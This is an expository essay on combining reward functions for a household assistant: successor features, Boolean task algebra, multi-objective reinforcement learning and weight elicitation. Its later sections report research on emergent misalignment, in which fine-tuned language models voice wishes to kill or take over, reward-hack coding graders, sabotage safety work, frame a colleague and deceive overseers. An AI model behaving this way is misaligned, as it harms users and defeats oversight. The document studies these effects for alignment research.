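If the makers know the exchange rates and then learn that they have changed, they may not have to train the assistant again. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for this case. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, $r = \phi \cdot w$, where $\phi$ lists the features and $w$ the weights. For each policy that the agent has learned, it stores the discounted amount of every feature that it can expect after each action. These amounts, $\psi^\pi(s,a)$, are the successor features, and

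$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w.$$

Suppose the assistant has learned two policies. One focuses on cleaning and is expected to produce 10 units of cleanliness and 1 of company. The other focuses on company and is expected to produce 2 units of cleanliness and 8 of company. If company has twice the weight of cleanliness, the policies score 12 and 18. If the weights are reversed, they score 21 and 12. Rescoring the policies requires no further training, because the weights don't affect what each policy produces.

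The assistant can also use generalised policy improvement instead of picking one policy for the whole day. At each step, it looks up the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is never worse than any of the stored ones. It can be better because the assistant can follow one policy in the kitchen and another in the living room.

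With this method, the agent that waited forever would go to a goal. Suppose it has stored one policy that goes to goal 1 and another that goes to goal 2. The method evaluates each policy on the total reward, so waiting one step is worth 0.9 under either policy and going to a goal is worth 1. The agent chooses the action with the higher value instead of adding the values of two incompatible plans.

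The new policy may not be the best possible one. With equal weights, the two household policies score 11 and 10. Folding the laundry beside the resident all afternoon might produce 8 units of cleanliness and 7 of company, for a score of 15, but if neither stored policy ever does this, the assistant may not discover it. Later research has closed much of this gap. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method called the option keyboard, which lets the weights vary with the state, so that an agent can avoid something at first and move towards it later. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) shows how to find a set of basic policies from which the option keyboard can produce the best behaviour for any weighting of the features.

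All of this assumes that the environment works the same way in every task and that the reward is a weighted sum of features the agent already tracks. As with the shared reward components, no choice of weights can express a concern that is missing from the list of features, such as the resident's jumpers. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, notes that it has been unclear which features would be useful across many later tasks. The agent also needs the weights. It can learn them if it receives the new task's reward while it acts, but no instrument measures the resident's overall reward at each step.

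### Combining goals with "and", "or" and "not"

Other tasks have goals that are either acceptable or not, and here it is possible to combine tasks without any weights. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to do this exactly. An agent that has learned task $A$ and task $B$ can immediately perform "$A$ or $B$", "$A$ and $B$" and "not $A$" by using

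$$\max(Q_A, Q_B), \qquad \min(Q_A, Q_B), \qquad Q_{\text{all}} + Q_{\text{none}} - Q_A.$$

Here $Q_{\text{all}}$ comes from a task in which every goal is acceptable, and $Q_{\text{none}}$ from one in which none is.

Ordinary Q-values aren't detailed enough for this because they describe only the best goal for each task, which is often the nearest one. The method therefore learns a separate value for ending at each goal. Suppose task $A$ is to reach the kitchen or the bedroom, and task $B$ is to reach the kitchen or the bathroom. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, ending in an acceptable room gives 2, and ending in any other room gives −0.1.

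| Room | Steps | Task A | Task B | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Bedroom | 2 | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| Bathroom | 3 | −0.4 | 1.7 | −0.4 | 1.3 |

Taking the minimum of the values correctly sends the agent to the kitchen, the only room that satisfies both tasks. Adding them would send it to the bedroom, because the bedroom is so close.

The proofs require that the tasks share an environment, that actions have no random effects, and that the tasks' rewards differ only at the goals. The full algebra also requires that there be only two rewards for reaching a goal, one for acceptable goals and one for the rest. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that violating most of these assumptions did little harm in their experiments.

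*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that, under these assumptions, the value of ending at a goal depends only on whether that goal is acceptable, so $Q_{\text{all}}$ and $Q_{\text{none}}$ contain all the values the agent needs. To combine two tasks, the agent combines their lists of acceptable goals and looks up the corresponding values. With 16 goals, the original method learns six sets of values, but two are enough.

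They also found that this simplicity can disappear when actions have random outcomes. A lift that stops at random on the first or second floor is a good choice for someone who would accept either floor but a bad one for someone who needs the first, so its value depends on the whole list of acceptable floors. In the worst case, every possible list of goals requires a different action, and 16 goals make 65,535 lists.

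Even in a deterministic environment, the algebra does only part of what a library has to do. It can find an outcome that satisfies two tasks, but it can't determine which task should take priority when no such outcome exists, because a list of acceptable goals doesn't record how much worse one failure would be than another. If the assistant can mop the hallway or comfort the resident but not both, "mop and comfort" has no acceptable goals, and the agent goes to whichever unacceptable goal it can reach with the smallest penalty along the way.

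### Many services and a person in charge

People could do the choosing instead of a machine. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that advanced AI could consist of many services that together perform any task people want, including developing new services, rather than a single agent pursuing its own overall goal. Sotala (2020) describes a service as an AI system that does a limited job with limited time and resources. For example, a translation service could be far better than any human translator but do nothing except translate.

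In this proposal, human goals direct the services, and models of what people approve or disapprove of help guide them. This resembles Christiano's case for narrow value learning, in which the machine helps with limited aims and the person decides how they fit together. If the resident has a cleaning service and a care service, neither needs a model of how much the other matters, because she decides which to use. Her priorities can change every day without anyone describing the change.

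Critics mainly object that people will not keep the services separate. A single agent that plans across many tasks may work better than services that wait for instructions, so someone will have a reason to connect them. Developers have also moved towards general models that handle many kinds of task instead of training a new system for each. This is consistent with Drexler's view, since one general model can carry out many bounded jobs, but it removes a practical obstacle to joining those jobs together.

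The same pressure would arise in one home. If the services conflicted 50 times a day and the resident needed 30 seconds to settle each conflict, she would spend 25 minutes a day giving instructions. Some conflicts, such as one over how to respond to a pan that catches fire while she is on the stairs, would be over before she could answer. She would soon ask for a service that settles the ordinary cases for her.

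Separate services would still make that household easier to run. Engineers could train the cleaning service without simulating everything else in the house, test it on its own, and reuse it in other homes. But this work would not show how much cleaning the resident would give up for an hour of company. The new service would have to learn that from the 50 decisions a day she had been making herself.

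## Can multi-objective methods supply the missing priorities?

An agent that adds up its modules' Q-values has to follow a weighted sum. Multi-objective reinforcement learning removes that restriction. At each step the agent receives a vector reward, a list with one number for each objective, and its makers can rank the resulting lists of totals by any rule they like. They can therefore state priorities that no set of weights describes, such as "never let care fall below this level", but they still have to find out whether those are the resident's priorities.

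### A plan that no weights select

One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. If one plan for the afternoon gives 6 points of cleaning and 5 of care, and another gives 5 of each, the assistant can discard the second without knowing the resident's priorities.

Choosing among the plans that remain takes a rule. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define several, all of which rank policies by their average totals:

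- *Weighted sum.* Multiply each total by a fixed weight and add.
- *Strict priority.* Compare policies on the most important objective, and use the next one only to break ties.
- *Worst-off objective.* Rank each policy by its lowest total.
- *Thresholds.* Count how many objectives reach a set minimum, or bring one objective up to its minimum and then maximise another.

These rules can disagree about very simple choices:

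| Plan | Cleaning | Care | Sum with equal weights of ½ | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean all afternoon | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Sit with her all afternoon | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Do some of each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Let the weight on cleaning be $w$ and the weight on care $1-w$. The plans score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no weights select the mixed plan, although neither of the others dominates it. The worst-off rule does select it. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, point out that no choice of weights selects plans in concave parts of the Pareto front, where it bends inwards. If the mixed plan scored 6 on each objective, the front would bulge outwards there, and any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

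Tossing a coin each afternoon between the first two plans gives an average of 5 points on each objective. That beats the mixed plan on both, so the makers would choose the coin even under the worst-off rule if they applied it to averages. The mixed plan is worth choosing only if every afternoon has to be acceptable. That is a reasonable requirement for care, because ten hours of company on Tuesday don't make up for a missed meal on Monday.

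A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, as presented in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023), gives two conditions under which the resident's overall value must be a weighted sum of the objectives, plus a constant. The first is that her overall preferences and those represented by each objective all satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk. The second is that she is indifferent between two options whenever they have equal value under every objective.

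A plan that is certain to give 5 points of each has the same averages as the coin toss, so the two plans tie on both objectives. If she prefers the certain plan because she wants some care every day, she violates the second condition, but her preferences can still be consistent.

A defender of weighted sums can reply that the objectives were badly measured. If cleaning and care both have diminishing returns, so that a total of $x$ points is really worth $\sqrt{x}$, the mixed plan scores $2 + 2 = 4$ and each of the others only 3.2. A sum now ranks the mixed plan above both of them and above the coin toss. But the square root applies to the total for the afternoon, so the value of the next minute of care depends on how much she has already had.

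### What a single reward can express

Ordinary reward functions can't depend on the past in this way. They depend only on the current state and action, and researchers call such rewards Markov. Skalse and Abate proved that if one Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as a multi-objective rule, then so does some weighted sum of the original rewards. A rule that isn't equivalent to a weighted sum is therefore out of reach. The exceptions are cases where there is nothing to trade off:

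| Rule | When one Markov reward is enough |
|---|---|
| Strict priority | Every reward that matters at all ranks policies in the same order or in exactly the reverse order |
| Worst-off objective | The same objective has the lowest total under every policy |
| Counting thresholds | No threshold separates one policy from another |
| One threshold, then another objective | Both rewards rank policies identically, all policies reach the threshold, or none exceeds it |

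The makers might imitate a strict priority for care by giving it a weight of 1,000 and cleaning a weight of 1. Suppose one plan scores 5 for care and 0 for cleaning, and another scores 4.99 and 20. Strict priority favors the first plan, but the weighted total favors the second, by 5,010 to 5,000. A larger weight would fix this pair. However, if an agent can choose its actions partly at random, two plans can differ in average care by an arbitrarily small amount, so the new weight would fail for some other pair. Few people would want strict priority anyway, since it gives up any amount of cleaning to gain a hundredth of a point of care.

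The theorem uses a strict definition of "express" that requires the reward to rank every policy correctly. Making one particular policy the best is much easier. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the policy always takes the same action in the same state, a reward of 1 for that action and −1 for any other is enough. Skalse and Abate chose the stricter definition because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. The easier kind of reward also doesn't help build a library, because whoever writes it must already know what the assistant should do in every state, including every conflict.

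Some of the failures disappear if the agent can remember more. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives examples of tasks that no Markov reward can express, and algorithms that detect them. One of its examples is like a resident who wants tea and coffee every day, in either order. If $m$ is the reward for her morning drink and $a$ the reward for her afternoon drink, both orders must score the same, and better than two teas or two coffees. But

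$$[m(\text{tea}) + a(\text{coffee})] + [m(\text{coffee}) + a(\text{tea})] = [m(\text{tea}) + a(\text{tea})] + [m(\text{coffee}) + a(\text{coffee})],$$

so the good days can't both beat the bad ones. Once the state includes what she drank in the morning, an ordinary reward can pay for variety. The worst-off rule for a single afternoon works the same way: the assistant keeps a running total for each objective and receives the lower one at the end.

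Even with memory, some rules cannot be represented by a single Markov reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which preferences can be. The preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth axiom about timing. Under the fifth, putting the same step before two possible futures may shrink the difference in value between them only by a factor that depends on that step.

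Their analysis shows that thresholds for averages can violate the axiom of independence, which requires the ranking of two plans to stay the same when each is mixed with the same third plan at the same odds. Suppose the assistant must provide at least 5 points of care on average and then clean as much as possible. Plan A gives 5 of care and 2 of cleaning, and plan B gives 3 of care and 8 of cleaning, so the assistant has to choose A. Now let a coin decide between the chosen plan and plan C, which gives 9 of care and no cleaning. The coin with A averages 7 of care and 1 of cleaning, and the coin with B averages 6 and 4. Both meet the threshold, so the assistant now has to choose B because it gives more cleaning.

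The problem seems to be this rule itself, not the reward function's inability to express it, because the rule lets good care on some days make up for poor care on others. A large penalty for every afternoon with less than 5 points of care would protect the resident better, and a single reward function with enough memory can express that.

Another axiom, completeness, is harder to defend. It requires that a person can compare any two options, even if only to find them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that expressing goals as a single reward rules out the possibility that two options are incomparable. Poverty in a democracy and comfort without political freedom might be such a pair. A vector reward can leave both unranked on the Pareto front. But an assistant has to act, so whoever picks from the front must choose without a ranking.

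### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising a reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness would need perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, memory to find them again, and social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess. They add that one number can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and treat multi-objective learning as a solution to special cases.

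Vamplew and colleagues replied that the single reward is the special case, because it is a vector with only one entry. Besides the plans that weights can't reach, they emphasise changes in priorities. If cleaning becomes less important, an agent that has seen only its total reward has no basis for adjusting, because it can't tell which part came from cleaning. Learning about each part separately would let it adjust almost at once, much as stored successor features do.

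They also argue from biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water and sex, and how much the brain values food relative to drink changes with hunger and thirst. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since a single reward can also depend on how hungry the animal is.

Vamplew and colleagues' strongest argument concerns safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives 1 point for each round pebble it collects and eventually persuades people to help, invents new technologies and builds a corporation to get more. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up all resources to make paperclips. They recommend separate objectives for things such as safety, so that people can see which trade-off led to a bad decision and correct it. They acknowledge that a superintelligent system might still deceive its overseers. Separate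 objectives also protect only what somebody has listed, so an agent with one reward for pebbles and another for saving energy could be just as dangerous.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues say their hypothesis is about the abilities that arise from pursuing a reward, not the older claim that rewards can represent all goals. A kitchen robot could become extremely capable by maximising cleanliness and still neglect a woman crying in the hallway. Even if Silver and colleagues are right about intelligence, it doesn't follow that anyone can write down what she values.

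Silver addressed the problem of goals more directly in a 2025 essay with Richard Sutton, quoted in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He suggested that a neural network could observe the agent's interactions with its user and environment and output a single reward, selecting and combining signals from the environment according to the user's goal. The agent would still maximise one number, but the network would have to contain the user's priorities, just as the combination rule in a library would.

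### Objectives that look different distances ahead

Weighted sums run into another difficulty if the objectives discount the future at different rates. Pitis illustrates this with someone who values both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two values gives:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
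| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. The same calculation gives the same answer tomorrow, so this person plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table. A household assistant could put off the resident's physiotherapy in the same way, since the exercises take months to help and a television programme is enjoyable tonight.

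Pitis proved that the problem extends beyond this example. If objectives can have different discount factors, no Markov combination of them can both satisfy Harsanyi's conditions and make today's preferences about tomorrow match those held tomorrow. If the discount factors are equal, a weighted sum meets both requirements.

Multiplying each weight by its objective's discount factor after every step fixes this. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$. Playing for one more day first is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 3 = 2.68$, so the person now starts work. The agent has to store only one extra number per objective.

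This makes the first day's preferences binding on all later days. Pitis argues against doing so over long periods because preferences change, and proposes shifting gradually from the old weights to current ones. The speed of that shift is another priority for which the makers would need a source.

### Where the weights come from

All of the rules need information about the resident. A weighted sum needs weights, thresholds need levels, and strict priority needs an order. The worst-off rule needs a common scale because it compares scores across objectives. Suppose one plan gives 4 points of cleaning and 4 of care, and another gives 3 and 9. The rule picks the first plan, which has the higher minimum. If the makers had measured cleaning in points half the size, the first plan would score 8 and 4 and the second 6 and 9, so the rule would pick the second.

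The simplest way to get the information is for the assistant to work out a range of plans in advance and let the resident pick one when the time comes. Suppose the plans offer 12 points of cleaning and 3 of company, 9 of cleaning and 6 of company, or 4 of cleaning and 8 of company, and she picks the second. If her values are a weighted sum, a point of company is worth at least 1 point of cleaning, because she gave up 3 points of cleaning for 3 of company. It is worth at most 2.5, because she turned down 2 more points of company that would have meant 5 fewer of cleaning.

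Such menus soon become too long as objectives are added. If the weights add up to 1 and the assistant considers only multiples of a tenth, there are 11 combinations of weights for two objectives, 66 for three and 92,378 for ten. Many combinations will lead to the same plan, but she can hardly inspect them all.

Asking well-chosen questions is more efficient. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) combines inverse reinforcement learning with human comparisons. The program first learns a separate reward from each set of demonstrations. It then starts with many possible weightings of these rewards and trains an agent on the average weighting. At intervals, someone is shown two stretches of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. Like other methods that allow for human error, *MORAL* assumes that the further apart the two weighted totals are, the more likely people are to pick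 the stretch with the higher one. Each answer makes some weightings more probable and others less. The program chooses the pair of stretches that should rule out the most weightings, whichever one the person picks.

In one test, an agent in a small grid world had 75 steps to help six people escape from a burning room and to fight the fire. It had a hand-written reward for fighting the fire and learned a reward for helping people from 50 demonstrations. After 25 questions, it saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.1 for fighting the fire. A standard method that learns one reward from comparisons alone saved 5.62 people and scored 12.3 after 1,000 questions. The comparison isn't quite even because the standard method didn't have the demonstrations or the fire reward.

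The simulated person answering the questions followed a strict priority, always preferring to save more people and considering the fire only to break ties. Weights could imitate this because the number of people saved is always a whole number. The fire was worth at most $75 \times 0.1 = 7.5$ points, so if the learned reward counted people exactly, any weight above 7.5 per person would rank single outcomes in the right order. Skalse and Abate's theorem therefore doesn't prevent weights from working well in a particular task.

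Another test shows how much the effect of the weights depends on the underlying rewards. Peschl and colleagues used one set of demonstrations of helping people and another of cleaning, both of which avoided breaking vases. They then gave answers that always favoured breaking more vases, but the agent still learned to break fewer, because no positive weighting of two rewards that both discourage breaking vases can favour breaking them. This is a useful safeguard if the demonstrators were right, but if they shared a bad habit, the resident couldn't correct it by answering questions about weights.

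Peschl and colleagues generated all the answers by formula. When they replaced a tenth of the answers with random ones, the agent's behaviour matched the intended priorities much less closely. A tired or unsure resident might answer even less consistently.

### Learning the priorities of several people

If the resident's husband also lives in the house, the two may agree about what counts as clean but not about how much cleanliness matters. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) assume the same of whole societies. Their method learns one shared score for each value and sorts people into groups that weight the values differently. They applied it to real data on how travellers choose between train routes.

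*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to sequences of actions. Each person answers two kinds of question about a pair of behaviours: which one better serves a given value, such as safety, and which one they prefer overall. The program learns what safety means from the answers about safety, and how much it counts from the overall preferences.

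In a test with 15 simulated firefighters who weighed professional practice against saving lives whatever the consequences, the learned groups reproduced 96.8% of overall preferences, compared with 92.2% for an existing method. With 28 simulated drivers who weighed arrival, safety and comfort, the figures were 90.8% and 89.0%.

The method was less successful at learning what the values meant. In the driving task, its comfort score agreed with only 74.8% of the judgements about which trip was more comfortable, although it predicted overall preferences much more accurately. A library could likewise predict most of a resident's choices and still misrepresent one of the values behind them, which would matter as soon as that value became more important.

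These tests can't show whether real people have such weights, because each simulated person had a fixed weighted sum. The weights came from the convex part of the Pareto front, and no simulated person wanted a plan like the one that gives 4 points of cleaning and 4 of care.

### Several scores in language-model training

Developers of language models also combine scores, and sometimes set the weights by hand. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains agents that search for information before answering a question. The reward is the accuracy of the answer plus 0.25 times a score for retrieving useful material, with both measured from 0 to 1. A fully correct answer always scores higher than a completely wrong one, but the retrieval bonus can outweigh a smaller difference in accuracy. For example, an answer with an accuracy of 0.6 and perfect retrieval scores 0.85, while one with an accuracy of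 0.8 and no useful retrieval scores 0.8.

To choose the weight, the researchers tried several values on 3,840 saved attempts, in groups of five at the same question, and checked how often the bonus reversed the order of two attempts. The bonus is particularly useful when all five answers are equally accurate, because accuracy alone then gives the agent nothing to learn from. The weight of 0.25 improves training while keeping the priority the researchers had already set, that right answers come first. It doesn't measure how much users care about either score.

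More often, people compare two answers and a program fits a single score to their choices. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show why giving such a program a more detailed description of the answers can make the fit worse. Suppose people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 two thirds of the time, answer 2 to answer 3 two thirds of the time, and answer 3 to answer 1 two thirds of the time. A crude description that can't tell answers 1 and 3 apart has to give them the same score, which wrongly implies that people choose between them evenly. A detailed description can tell all three apart, but then the differences between scores would have to satisfy

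$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + (r_3 - r_1) = 3\ln 2 \approx 2.08,$$

and the left-hand side is always zero.

Dong and colleagues divide the total error into information lost by a crude description and disagreement that no single score can represent. As descriptions became more detailed, the lost information fell and the disagreement rose. In experiments with synthetic data and people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

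In that analysis, cycles come from pooling the preferences of people who disagree. Each resident's own preferences can still be consistent, as each module's were when the three voted on cooking, mopping and laundry. Learning a separate score for each person and adding the scores with weights avoids the cycle, but someone has to decide how much each person counts.

### Asking only when the weights matter

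Multi-objective methods are most useful when the makers know some of the resident's priorities but not all of them. A single learned reward settles every conflict, including those its makers know nothing about. An agent that keeps the objectives separate can check whether its uncertainty about the weights affects the decision. Vamplew and colleagues recommend that the agent refer the decision to a person or shut down safely when it is too unsure which trade-off people would want.

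The resident's choice from the menu showed that a point of company is worth between 1 and 2.5 points of cleaning to her. A conversation worth 2 points of company is therefore worth between 2 and 5 points of cleaning. If the conversation would mean losing 1 point of cleaning, the assistant can go ahead with it. If it would mean losing 6, the assistant can clean instead. If it would mean losing 3, the assistant should ask her which she prefers, and her answer will narrow the value of a point of company to either 1 to 1.5 or 1.5 to 2.5 points of cleaning.

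After a few such answers, the assistant could settle most conflicts between cleaning and company without asking her. But the original range and each narrowing of it come from choices in which she gave up one for the other. If the assistant had only separate recordings of cleaning and conversation, the range would run from zero to infinity, and the assistant would have to ask her every time.

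## Do narrow rewards stay separate inside one trained network?

In a simple library, the makers can correct the cooking reward without changing how the assistant looks after the resident. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also learn from many task rewards, but these all adjust the same network. If the assistant ran on such a network and a carelessly designed cooking reward encouraged it to hide burnt dinners, it might also hide a missed dose of medicine, even though the care reward hadn't changed.

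### Many graders, one network

A language model is a policy that assigns probabilities to the possible next words of a text. To train one by reinforcement learning, developers have it write several answers to a prompt, score them with a grader, and adjust the network's parameters to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. Each kind of task has its own grader. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes training that checks the final answer to a maths problem, runs software in a closed test environment, or marks writing against a list of criteria. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi trained its model on over 100,000 coding tasks with automatic tests as graders, and the model also improved at maths and general reasoning.

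The simplest way to cover many tasks is to mix them. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) describes this method, in which each prompt goes to the grader for its own domain. If $p_i$ is the share of prompts from task $i$ and $J_i$ is the model's average score on them, training pushes up

$$\sum_i p_i J_i.$$

The tasks' shares of training don't set exchange rates between values, although the mix resembles a weighted sum. If the safety grader is never given coding answers and the coding grader is never given safety answers, neither one scores a trade-off between safety and coding. The shares still matter because the tasks compete for the same parameters.

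A small training step that improves task $i$ changes the score on task $j$ by about

$$\eta\,\nabla J_i \cdot \nabla J_j,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and the gradient $\nabla J$ lists how fast a score rises as each parameter increases. If every task had its own parameters, this product would be zero for any two different tasks. In a shared network it can be positive or negative. With only two parameters, let the gradient for cooking be $(3, 1)$ and the gradient for care be $(-1, 2)$. For every 10 points that a small step adds to the cooking score, it takes 1 point off the care score, because $3\times3 + 1\times1 = 10$ and $3\times(-1) + 1\times2 = -1$.

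Ma and colleagues measured this kind of interference in a model with 30 billion parameters. They trained it to follow instructions, then to solve maths problems, then to fix software. They scored it against specialist models, counting each specialist's improvement in its own domain as 100%. The final model scored 98% for instructions but only 57% for maths, and its maths got worse while it was learning to fix software. A model trained on a mix of all three domains from the start averaged 88%. The best method, at 94%, was to train a separate specialist for each domain and then train one model to learn from all of them.

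Training specialists seems closer to building a library, because developers can redo one specialist without affecting the rest. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists this way, including ones for safety and human preferences. But in Ma and colleagues' version, each prompt has only one specialist as its teacher, so the final model doesn't learn from any teacher how to weigh one domain against another. The domains also share parameters again once the final model starts learning from the specialists.

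### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Training on a narrow task can also change behaviour that no grader is checking. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. When they asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes said it was willing to kill people or wanted to take over the world.

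How often this happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two controls that Betley's team also ran. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. Since the educational examples were also insecure, insecure code alone can't explain the change. The model seems to have learned something from the apparent reason for writing the code.

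Other kinds of bad training also affect behavior outside the trained task. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct answers in the same fields had no such effect. Reinforcement learning produced similar results when a grader gave higher scores to wrong answers. A score carries much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training draws on something already in the model.

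Many models don't show the effect, though. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, then asked them to complete 240 sentences. One sentence was about what the speaker would do after being betrayed. When trained on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 would "end the friendship", but when trained on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun. GPT-4o showed the effect, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one.

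Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned the coding task before their other answers changed. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the skill after 8 of 40 training steps, with no significant loss of alignment. This suggests that developers can sometimes teach a narrow skill without harming the model's other behavior by stopping training early. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule and found no strong runs that fitted the examples equally well while keeping better conduct elsewhere. Both results could be right if a model keeps fitting its examples more closely after it has learned the skill.

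### Characters already in the model

To find out why narrow training had broad effects, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results with features in four open models and linked those features to web texts about villains and domination. On this account, training on insecure code strengthens a type of character that the model had already learned from earlier training text, and that character then also affects its answers about money and friendship.

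Broad misalignment may therefore be hard to separate from the narrow behaviour being trained. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of internal directions that four unrelated kinds of bad advice have in common. Blocking these directions during one model's training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. But blocking the shared directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the researchers could not remove the broad misalignment alone.

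Some of the evidence may come from accidental features of the training data. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to reverse the effects of training on insecure code, which suggests that the damage is shallow. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models also seemed to recover almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers corrected for length, they could move the models back and forth between misalignment and good behavior.

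### Cheating on coding tasks

The bad answers in these experiments were deliberate, but reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task, can arise by accident. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic took a model that knew about such exploits and trained it on coding tasks where they worked. According to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), the model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

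MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced this wider misbehaviour by changing how the training prompt presented the cheating. One explanation is that a model that cheats with permission isn't learning to disobey. Like the educational version of the insecure code, this result is a problem for the idea of a library of task rewards. The same grader can reward the same trick in two training runs and affect behaviour on other tasks differently, so knowing a task's reward isn't enough to predict those effects.

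In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. Their models cheated consistently but did not become consistently misaligned. In the runs for which they give detailed results, the average rate of misbehaviour ranged from about 2% to 15%, and much of it came from one test. The model with the highest average framed a colleague 71% of the time but gave misaligned answers to only 4.4% of questions like Betley's. Changing the prompt had a less clear effect than in Anthropic's study, and on two tests misbehaviour was highest with prompts meant to prevent the spread.

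Reward hacking therefore seems to lead to only some other kinds of misbehavior. Wang and colleagues also found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight without causing broad misalignment. Deceiving an overseer resembles cheating a grader much more than a crime such as bank robbery does.

### Training on good conduct

If bad behavior learned in training can spread to other tasks, good behavior might too. Jagadeesh and colleagues, at OpenAI, replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They compared this model with one that had the same amount of training on only the usual data. The new model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Its improvement was statistically significant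 on 30 tests, and it was significantly worse on three.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model using added conversations that were all about health. It did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The topics of the conversations don't seem to explain the gains. When the researchers rewarded general helpfulness on the full set of conversations, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding good conduct had improved seven.

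As a downside, the training raised refusals in everyday chats from 1.5% to 2.7%. But greater caution does not explain all of the improvement, because when both models answered the question, the one trained on good conduct still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

Good conduct training may also limit how far a later bad lesson spreads. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models to give bad medical advice. One had first learned good conduct through reinforcement learning, and the other had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Their scores fell by:

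| Test | No reinforcement learning | Trained on good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
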